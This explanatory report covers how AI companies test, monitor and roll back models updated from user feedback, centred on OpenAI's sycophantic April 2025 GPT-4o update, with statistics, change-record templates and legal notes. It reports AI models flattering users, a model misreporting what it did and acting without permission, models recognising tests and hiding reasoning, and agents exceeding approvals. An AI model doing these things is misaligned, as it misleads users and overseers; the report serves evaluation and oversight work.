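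The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. A version known inside the company as HH stood out in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

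In OpenAI's own, milder account, some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, others were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company weighed good test and A/B results against the testers' unease and launched the update because users had liked it. OpenAI later said this was the wrong call.

OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although the risk was well known by then. A researcher had described sycophancy in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work hadn't reached the people who approved releases.

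Without a sycophancy test, managers had no number to compare with the A/B result, only a feeling. The order of the checks may have made this harder. OpenAI lists expert use before the A/B test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries place the Model Behavior team's check after it, when managers already knew which version users preferred.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
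| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | It finished the release, and CEO Sam Altman announced improvements to "both intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Users complained about flattery while OpenAI watched early results; late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
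| Friday 2 May | It published its longer account of what had gone wrong |

One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

The public noticed within two days what the A/B test had missed. This is probably partly because people in an A/B test see only the answers to their own questions, and may enjoy being told that their plan is brilliant. People who post their answers online can see that the assistant praises everyone's plan. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI would still have needed to read what users were writing, because thumbs-up ratings were unlikely to fall.

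The changed system prompt was a stopgap that OpenAI could apply in one night, but the company later noted that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

The rollback didn't fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. A company that tests an update only against the version it replaces could therefore approve one that is no worse but still bad for users, so it also needs to test against a limit that stays the same for every release.

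### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI's first explanation came within days. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The account of 2 May made more specific promises about testing:

- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems would become reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the evidence was only a tester's judgement.
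- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- Expert use would count for more in the final decision.
- OpenAI would improve its fixed tests and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the release process.
- It would test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest evidence of change is in OpenAI's tests, which by August 2025 measured sycophancy both on fixed conversations and in live use. On the fixed conversations, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, GPT-5's main model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. Like Cursor's results, these percentages are relative changes from a starting rate that the company doesn't give.

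OpenAI then extended its tests to related harms. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to GPT-5 and created new test sets for it. By November, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the standard safety review before a release included mental health and emotional reliance.

Whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches is harder to judge. GPT-5.1 Instant, the faster of the two new models, did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version in the fixed tests. Early A/B results also suggested a decline, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that it was still better than the August version and that the company was investigating.

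Releasing the update despite a possible regression didn't break OpenAI's promise, because the company hadn't promised to stop an update over every small decline. Disclosing the possible regression was also a clear improvement on the April update, whose release notes OpenAI admitted had said too little. But the addendum gives no figure for how large a decline would have stopped the launch, and the August version will become easier to match as the models improve in other ways.

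Commercial pressure on these decisions continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, warned employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by year's end. There is no evidence that this goal overrode a later test result, but HH had won partly because more users came back daily.

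### Why a test must not share the reward's blind spot

More users in the A/B test wouldn't have saved the April update. OpenAI had partly trained it on thumbs, and then used thumbs, along with users' choices and their return visits, to judge it. A simplified version of the problem is

approval = quality + ½ × flattery

with both measured in points. The figures below are invented.

| | Quality | Flattery | Approval |
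|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 10 | 65 |
| Update A | 62 | 10 | 67 |
| Update B | 58 | 30 | 73 |

Training on approval pushes the model towards update B, and an A/B test that measures approval also ranks B best. A larger test would produce the same wrong ranking with greater statistical confidence. Only a separate measure of quality or flattery would show that B is worse than the version it replaces.

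Comparing many candidates by user approval increases the risk of choosing a flattering one. If twenty versions are about equally good but differ in how much they flatter, the one with the highest approval will usually be among the most flattering, even if none were trained on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

A test can miss the same problems as the training if both rely on the same judge or the same users. For example, predicted heart reactions would be a much weaker release check for a model that had been trained on them. An AI judge that rates polished answers above corrected ones will also give high ratings to a model trained on its ratings.

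OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. If the same grader also scored the fixed test, part of the fall from 0.145 to 0.052 on that test could come from the model learning what the grader misses. OpenAI doesn't say whether the graders were the same. The A/B measurement is better evidence in one respect, because it used live conversations, but a person or an automated grader still had to decide which answers were sycophantic.

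For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI separated training from testing more explicitly in at least one area, resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI uses other AI models to write these prompts. In its fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that had written none of the training data. If Astra had only learned to recognise the attackers it trained against, it should have scored lower on the new attacker's prompts.

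A company could test for sycophancy by adding mistaken beliefs to factual questions, as Shapira and colleagues did, and having a program count how often the model adopts them. This test misses flattery about poems or business plans, where there is no single correct answer, so people who did not label the training data would have to judge those responses.

Human judges need checking too. OpenAI compared an AI grader's verdicts on factual claims with human verdicts and found that they agreed 75% of the time. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more of the factual errors. A low agreement rate is a reason to review the disputed cases, because the rate alone doesn't show who was right.

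### Why A/B tests miss rare harm

Sycophancy was common in the April update, and the A/B test misread it. With rare harm, the difficulty is having enough cases to count. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the old version's answers does serious harm, and an update doubles that rate. The company gives each version a million prompts, so it can expect about 10 cases from the old version and 20 from the new one. The usual way to compare two such counts is

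z = (20 − 10) ÷ √(20 + 10) ≈ 1.8

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. Here the harm has doubled, but z is still below 1.96, so the result is not statistically significant.

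The actual counts would also vary around 10 and 20, so a test of this size would miss a true doubling about 55% of the time. The company would need about 2.4 million prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 43 million to have the same chance of detecting a 20% increase.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the cases are independent and that the company finds them all. If the cases come in pairs, because a user who gets one harmful answer tends to get another, z falls to about 1.3. A classifier might find every harmful answer but also flag 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. The company would then be comparing about 1,010 flags with 1,020, and z would be about 0.2. People would have to read all 2,000 or so flagged answers to recover the original comparison.

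A test that finds no harmful answers is not very reassuring either. If none appears among a million test answers, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in a million. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week around the time of the April update. If each of them received only one answer a week, that rate would mean 1,500 harmful answers a week.

OpenAI acknowledges in the addendum on GPT-5.1 that its early measurements of harmful answers in sensitive conversations have "wide error bars", because such answers are extremely rare and its A/B tests are relatively small. The company continues measuring after the launch to get a more precise estimate.

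Fixed tests avoid this problem by concentrating on difficult cases. Suppose testers write 1,000 prompts on which the old version does harm 5% of the time and the new version 10%. They would expect 50 harmful responses from the old version and 100 from the new one, which gives a z of about 4.2 with a thousandth as many prompts. OpenAI's tests work roughly this way. They typically use very long conversations in which older models have already given bad answers, which makes the new model more likely to continue in the same way.

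Fixed tests provide little evidence of how often a harm happens in ordinary use, and they contain only situations that somebody thought to include. Their results can also conflict with those of A/B tests. On mental health, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version in the fixed tests and slightly better in the A/B test, although with low confidence. The model may have become worse in extreme conversations and better in common ones, or the A/B difference may have been chance.

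A staged release eventually provides enough data to detect the difference. With ten million prompts for each version, the company could expect 100 harmful answers from the old version and 200 from the update, and z would be about 5.8. But by then the update would have given about 100 more harmful answers than the old version would have. For serious harms, the company should therefore use the fixed tests to decide whether to begin the release, and the staged release to catch what those tests missed.

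### Who may stop a release

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns researchers raised about its models' behaviour during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent.

A new OpenAI model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system follows people's intentions. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relays The Wall Street Journal's reporting, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe.

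None of these reports names training on user feedback as a cause, but the decision to stop the release is relevant because deception tests contributed to it. Sixteen months earlier, in May 2025, OpenAI was still using its deception tests mainly to track progress. An A/B test might not have stopped the release, since users don't complain about false reports they believe.

An agent can also do damage inside the company before customers get it. OpenAI therefore required GPT-6 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, then restricted it for a period before offering it more widely as a coding agent. Most of the checks in the April 2025 process came too late to prevent such harm.

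The right to stop a release has little effect if the people who hold it must also meet a target for daily users. It helps to give the decision to someone else and to write down how much decline is acceptable before the results arrive, because almost any decline can look acceptable close to a launch date. If managers overrule a failed test, they should record why so that others can later check their reasoning.

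Testers' unease needs a different rule because it isn't expressed as a number. A company could let its expert testers pause an update until staff find out what is bothering them. In April 2025 this might have taken a few days. Staff could have written 100 messages describing bad plans, given them to the old and new versions, and counted how often each praised the plan. If the new version had praised bad plans no more often than the old one, the launch could have gone ahead.

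This rule would cause some unnecessary delays because testers have their own tastes. Many users liked warmth that the experts found excessive, and when OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. A pause to investigate is easier to justify than a permanent veto because it requires the testers' colleagues to look for evidence without assuming that the testers are right.

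### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with a real user, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The AI publication Transformer described GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well to pass.

Test results could be misleading if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of test cases and 10% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 0.2% of test cases and 1.8% of real conversations, a rate nine times as high.

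OpenAI looks for this suspicion in the model's written reasoning. It counts cases where the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and separately identifies those where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. The count is best read as a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing so. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

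More realistic tests should help, because real tasks are probably harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

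Companies can also look for a gap between a model's performance in tests and with real users by applying the same grader to test conversations and to similar real ones from the first stage of a release. If the model does clearly worse with real users, the tests were too easy to recognise as tests or left out something that those users do. The company should hold the release at that stage until it knows which explanation is right.

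## Monitoring, recording and reversing changes

After a full release, a company can measure far more conversations than it could in any test, but it no longer has a control group because everyone has the new version. To judge the update, it needs other comparisons and a record of what it changed. It also needs a way to reverse the change.

In spring 2026, three separate changes made Claude Code worse. One changed how much the agent reasoned by default, one was a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and one was an instruction to write less. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

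To make responses shorter, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic didn't run a broader set of ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) until the investigation, when it found a 3% drop in quality. It withdrew the instruction four days after adding it.

None of these changes involved training on user feedback, but a bad update from such training would be just as hard to find. Investigators can separate the effects of overlapping changes only if they know which users had which version and when.

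### What to measure

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) use the term "oversight metrics" for measures that should stay out of the reward but still be monitored. They ask developers to explain why each one is excluded and why it still needs monitoring.

| What to measure | Example | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| The signal being optimised | Share of edits that users keep | It rises much faster than tests predicted |
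| An independent measure | Reviewers' verdicts on a random sample of answers | It stays flat or falls while the signal rises |
| Task outcomes | Bugs that appear in the agent's code within a month | Users repair more of the work they had accepted |
| Refusals | Harmless requests refused and harmful ones accepted | Either rate goes up |
| Sycophancy | Share of users' mistaken beliefs that the assistant adopts | It rises in long conversations or with memory on |
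| Signs of dependence | Users who hand over personal decisions | The share grows the longer people use the product |
| Results by user group | All of the above by language, task, account age and memory setting | One group does worse while the average holds steady |

These measures are most informative in pairs. If users keep more of an agent's edits but find more bugs in them a month later, the agent has probably learned to write code that looks right. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests also have to be counted separately. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and an assistant refuses 45 of them along with 5 harmless ones. After an update, it refuses 30 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. The overall refusal rate is 5% both times, although the assistant now handles both kinds of request worse.

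Dependence is harder to measure because heavy use isn't a problem in itself. A translator may use an assistant all day without losing any judgement. It's more useful to ask a random sample of users how they make decisions and whether they still talk to other people about their problems, then repeat the questions months later.

The company should sample more heavily from small groups it has reason to worry about, because a random sample may include too few of their turns to reveal a decline. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of 10,000 turns will contain about 200 from that group. A ten-point fall in the group's results would lower the overall average by only 0.2 points, and would be barely distinguishable from chance even in the group's own figures.

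A measure can also lose its independence even if it is never part of the reward. A company that produces a checkpoint every five hours makes about 34 release decisions a week. If it rejects every checkpoint that does badly on a sycophancy test, the ones it keeps will gradually become better suited to that test's particular questions. The company should keep some questions out of these decisions and use them for occasional checks.

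There is little agreement on how to do any of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops. The researchers found no settled way to establish a baseline or to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review, and too little research on feedback loops between people and AI systems. Workshop participants warned that pop-up surveys mostly reach unhappy users and that monitoring can itself invade privacy. They also asked how often to monitor, and one said, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report lists these problems but doesn't prescribe answers, so each company still has to choose and justify its own thresholds.

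### Keeping some users on an old version

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who stay on an old version while everyone else gets the updates. If a company releases a checkpoint every five hours and keeps the group on one version for 30 days, it can measure the combined effect of 144 updates, most of them too small to test alone.

A longer experiment can reverse the result of a short one. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes how Facebook gave a random group of users a feed whose ranking put less weight on quality. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group.

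One reason is that users may respond strongly to a new feature and then lose interest as they get used to it (*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, 2023). Another is that some effects build up slowly. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to show half of its long-term effect on the number of daily users, according to *Evaluating for the long term*.

A short test can even get the direction of the effect wrong. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically that an A/B test can find that more users stay even though the change drives users away in the long run. Here is an invented example that starts with 1,000 loyal and 1,000 casual users:

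| | Loyal users who stay each month | Casual users who stay each month | Users after 1 month | Users after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95% | 50% | 1,450 | 541 |
| Update | 94% | 52% | 1,460 | 476 |

After a month, the update is ahead because it has kept 20 more casual users and lost only 10 more loyal ones. By the end of the year, almost all the casual users have left under either version, but the update's small extra loss of loyal users each month has added up.

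To maintain a holdout group, the company has to keep the old version running, and the people in the group miss improvements. They should still get urgent safety fixes, although the comparison then can't measure the effect of those fixes. If a team shares skill files, the company should assign the whole team to one version, or the files could spread the new version's behavior to the holdout group.

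*SQR* (2018), a guide to online experiments, warns that companies often leave long holdouts running and eventually end them without learning anything. It recommends long holdouts only when the company has a clear question. A company that trains on its users' reactions has one, because it needs to know whether a long series of updates that each looked good has left users better off.

### Repeating the same tests

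Results from holdout groups arrive slowly, so the company also needs to run its fixed test set on every checkpoint, with the same judge and settings each time. If it replaces an AI judge, it should have both the old and new judges score the same earlier checkpoint. Otherwise, lower scores from a stricter judge could be mistaken for a decline in the model.

The fixed test set must also stay out of the training data. When complaints reveal a problem that the set missed, as they did with Claude Code, testers can put the new cases in a separate set so that results on the original set remain comparable over time.

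### How slow drift escapes an alarm

Suppose a company samples 10,000 turns from each checkpoint of a coding agent. The agent initially edits code in 60% of turns, but this rate falls by 0.2 percentage points at every checkpoint, perhaps because the agent is learning to ask questions instead of making risky edits, as Jackson and colleagues found with Composer.

The measured rate also varies by chance. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is

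√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0049, or 0.49 points

Suppose an alarm fires when the rate falls by more than three standard errors. If it compares each checkpoint with the previous one, both measurements contain chance error, so the standard error of the difference is larger:

√2 × 0.49 = 0.69 points

Three of these equal 2.08 points, about ten times the real drop, so the alarm is not expected to fire at any checkpoint, however long the decline lasts. After 100 checkpoints, about three weeks, the agent would edit code in only 40% of turns.

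Now suppose the alarm compares each checkpoint with a fixed reference of 60%, which the company measured on a sample so large that its error is negligible. Only the error in the new measurement matters, so the threshold is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 points.

| Checkpoints after the reference | Expected rate | Drop from the previous checkpoint (alarm at 2.08) | Drop from the reference (alarm at 1.47) |
|---|---|---|---|
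| 1 | 59.8% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 59.2% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 58.6% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 58.4% | 0.2 | 1.6: expected to fire |

With one checkpoint every five hours, the eighth comes after 40 hours, and there is about a 90% probability that the alarm will have fired by then. If the reference came from only 10,000 turns, the threshold would again be 2.08 points, and the alarm would be expected to fire at the eleventh checkpoint, after 55 hours.

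Larger samples would make the comparison with the previous checkpoint more sensitive, but the company would need about 1.1 million turns from each checkpoint for a drop of 0.2 points to reach three standard errors.

A fixed reference also produces some false alarms. With no drift, this alarm would go off by chance about once every five months. A company that tracked twenty unrelated measures this way would get a false alarm about every eight days, so it makes sense to check a second sample before reversing a change.

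An alarm doesn't identify the cause, but the holdout group can help narrow it down. If the edit rate has also fallen in that group, users are probably asking for different things. If it has fallen only among people with the new version, the model is the more likely cause. The company shouldn't change the reference each time it accepts a new checkpoint, because it would then be comparing each version only with the previous one.

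### Reward Reports

Someone who investigates an alarm needs to know what changed and why. Many AI developers publish a model card, a short document on what a model is for and how well it performs, but a model card describes only one version. Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports for systems that keep learning after release. A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details: who runs the system, when this version of the reward applies and whom to contact.
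2. Optimisation intent: what the reward is for, which measures are in it, which are outside it and how the system might exploit it.
3. Institutional interface: who is affected and how they can contest what the system does.
4. Implementation: how developers calculate the reward, where the data comes from and how often they retrain.
5. Evaluation: which tests the system has passed and how well they predict its behaviour in use.
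6. Maintenance: when to revise the report, which events require an earlier revision, and a log of changes.

Gilbert and colleagues regard the change log as the main difference between the documentation they propose and other kinds. They illustrate it with a hypothetical system that uses self-driving cars to smooth traffic on a California freeway. After release, the system earned a lower average reward than simulations had predicted, which triggered a review. The simulated road was 500 metres long, too short for traffic jams to form, so the developers extended it to 800 metres. The log links the unexpected result to its explanation and the change that followed.

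They also completed a Reward Report for a real system, Meta's BlenderBot 3, with help from its designers. The report covers the chatbot's thumbs ratings and safety checks in detail. However, Meta hadn't made public how often it would retrain the model, and the team hadn't specified what would trigger an updated report. By January 2023, five months after the chatbot's release, there were no updates to log. Later that year, Meta's researchers described a retrained version, which would have been an obvious first entry.

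The BlenderBot example suggests that the template is good at exposing unanswered questions. Gilbert and colleagues didn't test whether companies that fill it in make fewer mistakes, and a company could complete every section without acting on any of it.

### A sample change record

A Reward Report covers the whole system, so each update also needs a shorter record. The hypothetical entry below continues the drift example. The company has found that the agent was asking needless questions, and it is changing the reward to stop this.

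| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | 109: discourage needless questions |
| Reason | The edit-rate alarm fired at checkpoint 108, eight after the reference |
| Expected effect | Edit rate back to 59–61% within two days |
| Versions | Checkpoint 108 → 109; reference checkpoint 100; reward model 9; system prompt 31; test judge 4 |
| Signals and weights | Edit still in the code after an hour: 0.6 (was 0.7). No dissatisfied follow-up: 0.3 (unchanged). Any question was necessary, as judged by a model that annotators check: 0.1 (new) |
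| Data source and period | 1.2 million turns with checkpoint 108, 3–5 March 2026, only from users who allow training |
| Filters | At most 50 turns per account; no conversations flagged for safety |
| Tests | Solved 71% of fixed tasks (reference 71%, limit 69%). Asked needless questions in 5% of test conversations (checkpoint 108: 7%). Falsely reported success in 1.1% of tasks (limit 1.5%) |
| Known side effects | In a small A/B test, users undid 4.4% of edits, up from 4.0% |
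| Approver | Head of evaluation, who has no usage target |
| Reversal plan | Return all users to checkpoint 100 if users undo more than 5% of edits; the engineer on duty may do this without asking. Keep data from 109 and its successors out of training |
| Result after a week | Edit rate 59.8%; users undid 4.3% of edits; no reversal |

It helps to write down the expected effect before the release, because afterwards people tend to find an explanation for whatever happened. Gilbert and colleagues recommend recording these expectations so that researchers can later check how well the developers understood their system. The reversal plan names checkpoint 100 rather than the previous version, checkpoint 108, because checkpoint 108 already had the problem.

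Software can fill in the versions, data and test results in each change record, which matters when a company releases several checkpoints a day. A person should write the reason for the change, its expected effect and its known side effects. Minor updates need these entries too, since one lesson OpenAI drew from its April 2025 update was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

### Later proposals and official guidance

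More recent proposals extend record-keeping beyond the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with a fixed baseline, and reassessing the agent when drift passes a set threshold. For government agencies that use AI, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a file that states how the agency will detect drift, what would trigger a review, and how the agency would retrain or adjust the system. The file would be longer for systems that influence high-stakes decisions.

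Official US guidance is voluntary and still developing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them. It recommends clear criteria for incidents and near misses, retained evidence and a quick way to stop an agent. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. Companies can borrow a structure from this guidance, but it sets no limit on how much more sycophantic a model may become before someone has to act.

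### Logging changes to memory

An agent that writes its own notes can change many times between checkpoints. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (Biswas, Bhatt and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) describes an imaginary customer-support agent that learns from thousands of conversations to offer refunds beyond what company policy allows. The company has saved the agent's original prompt, but nothing in it mentions these refunds. The paper proposes storing regular snapshots of what an agent has learned, so that operators can replay parts of its history and trace where a behavior came from.

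*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records changes to an agent's rules in the same log as its other events. An operator can replay a task under the old rules and see where the agent's behaviour diverges. Neither paper tests its design on an agent that modifies itself, so the practical benefits are unproven.

For the design firm whose agent had stopped asking before it emailed clients, a useful log entry might look like this:

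| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old note | "Ask before emailing clients." |
| New note | "The owner approves emails to clients." |
| Source | The owner approved three emails, on 4, 9 and 11 May |
| Written by | The agent, using checkpoint 109 |
| User's approval of the note | None |
| Files based on it | Skill file for client updates |
| Later uses | Six tasks, including two emails sent without approval |

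A reviewer can see from this entry that the agent relaxed a restriction without permission, and can tell which skill file to correct and which two emails to check. A snapshot of the memory would show only the new note, so the log has to record when the agent uses a note as well as when it writes one.

Such a log is also a second copy of the user's private information. If the user deletes a note, the company should delete its text from the log too and record only that it was deleted and when. Investigators will then be unable to replay some tasks exactly, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for fully deleting the note.

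### Ways to reverse a change

The right method depends on where the unwanted change is stored, and a company may need several at once.

| Method | Typical speed | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | Minutes to a day | Everything the model has learned since then, good or bad | Memories, prompts and data from the bad version |
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Some of the unwanted behaviour | The tendency in the weights |
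| Remove a signal and retrain | Hours to weeks | The signal's direct influence on the new model | Its influence on older reward models and data |
| Purge memories | Minutes, once the company has found them | The notes | Skill files and other notes based on them |

Restoring a checkpoint is the most complete way to undo training, but an old checkpoint may not work properly with newer prompts, tools or memories. A company should therefore save each checkpoint with the prompts, tools and memories used alongside it, and practise restoring them together. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

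A new prompt can be a temporary fix, but it also needs testing. In the Claude Code case, a short instruction about style made the agent worse at programming.

If a company sets the weight of thumbs ratings to zero but continues training from the current checkpoint, the remaining rewards may not remove the habits the model learned from the ratings. A cleaner but slower method is to return to a checkpoint from before the ratings were added and repeat the later training without them. Removing the ratings also means losing their benefits. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

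Memory can preserve a change that everyone thinks they have reversed. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and aware of uncertainty. He then replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent and let it store memories of users who wanted speed and confidence. Finally, he restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent showed the decisive style on five difficult workplace tasks:

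| Description | Memories | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | From the decisive period | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | From the decisive period | 5.4 |

The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68, or about two-thirds. With only five tasks and one type of model, the exact figure means little. But the model's weights never changed, so the memories are the obvious explanation, and deleting them would have returned the agent to its original state. A company that restores an old prompt or checkpoint should therefore also check the memories that agents wrote under the bad version.

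### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back an update does not undo its effects on users. Someone may already have sent a message the assistant wrote, stopped taking a medicine or merged faulty code into a product. Others may have grown used to constant praise and find the restored version cold. The company can use its logs to find people the bad version may have harmed and tell them what happened. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend coordinating with affected parties after an incident and strengthening controls before agents resume work.

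Feedback on the bad version also remains in the company's data after a rollback. Suppose a company trains on the last 30 days of ratings, and a flattering version was live for 40 of those 720 hours. Unless someone removes the ratings of that version, they will make up about 5.6% of the next training set, and some will praise its flattery. Training the restored checkpoint on them could teach it to flatter users again.

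A company can easily remove bad ratings if every rating is labelled with the checkpoint that produced the answer. Tracing their indirect effects is harder. For example, the company may have used the ratings to train a reward model, which then helped to choose training examples for another assistant. The company needs a record of which data went into each reward model and checkpoint, so that it can find every model trained directly or indirectly on the bad data and retrain or retire it.

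Even ratings collected after a rollback may be affected by the bad version for a while. A user who has come to expect flattery might give the restored version a thumbs down for an honest answer. The company can check for this by comparing these ratings with those from the holdout group, whose members never used the bad version. If the holdout group rates the same kind of answer clearly higher, the company should wait before training on everyone else's ratings.

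### Reviewing every update or setting limits

A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year. If three people spent two hours reviewing each one, the company would need about six full-time staff for the work. The delay would be a bigger problem, because a two-day review would last as long as nine or ten training cycles, and the company's data would no longer come from the version it was about to train.

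Reviewing every update gives people a chance to notice problems that no one thought to measure. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about an update, but the company released it anyway. Staff who see 34 nearly identical updates a week may also stop reading them carefully. Making fewer, larger updates would reduce the number of reviews, but each update would combine more changes, so the cause of a problem would be harder to find.

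The alternative is to review a set of limits once and let an update pass automatically if it stays within them. Reasonable limits would require that:

- the signals, weights, data sources and filters stay the same;
- every test result stays within a set distance of the fixed reference, for each user group as well as on average;
- the agent gets no new tools or permissions;
- the company has an earlier version ready to restore and has tested it.

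Anything else would go to a full review. These rules would have sent the April 2025 update to full review because it added thumbs ratings to the reward. In the drift example, a limit of 1.5 points below the reference would let seven updates through and would be expected to stop the eighth.

Limits cover only what the company measures, which is their main weakness. Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the system that is changing, which for Cursor's cycle would mean every five hours. Only automatic tests can run that often. A practical compromise is for people to review the combined effect of all the updates weekly, including a random sample of real conversations and recent complaints.

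An agent's limits can also loosen too easily. Biswas and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask a supervisor for more freedom and earn it permanently by handling similar cases well. Customers would probably like Alice's generous refunds, so if satisfaction counted as handling a case well, she would earn the right to give away more money. Only outcomes that the agent isn't trained to improve should count towards giving it more freedom.

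Approved limits suit a coding agent whose users can undo its edits, provided that the company measures the total change from a fixed reference and people review it regularly. They don't suit an agent that can send payments or an assistant that advises people in a crisis, because a rollback can't undo the harm. A full review is usually worth the delay for those systems.

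## Meeting legal duties for systems that change after release

Lawmakers have also tried approving limits on future changes once instead of reviewing every update. The EU's AI Act and US medical device law both let a company describe changes in advance and then make them without a new assessment. Both schemes suit products with one defined purpose, such as ranking job applicants or reading X-rays. A general assistant mostly falls outside them, and its provider has fewer duties.

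### Which EU rules reach a general assistant

Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means the Act covers an assistant whether or not it learns from its users. Learning brings extra duties only if the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on its purpose. The Act lists eight high-risk areas, including hiring, education and access to essential services. It also treats AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, as high-risk.

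In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the AI Act to postpone most of the high-risk rules. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The original deadline for the listed areas was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

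| Duty | General assistant | High-risk system |
|---|---|---|
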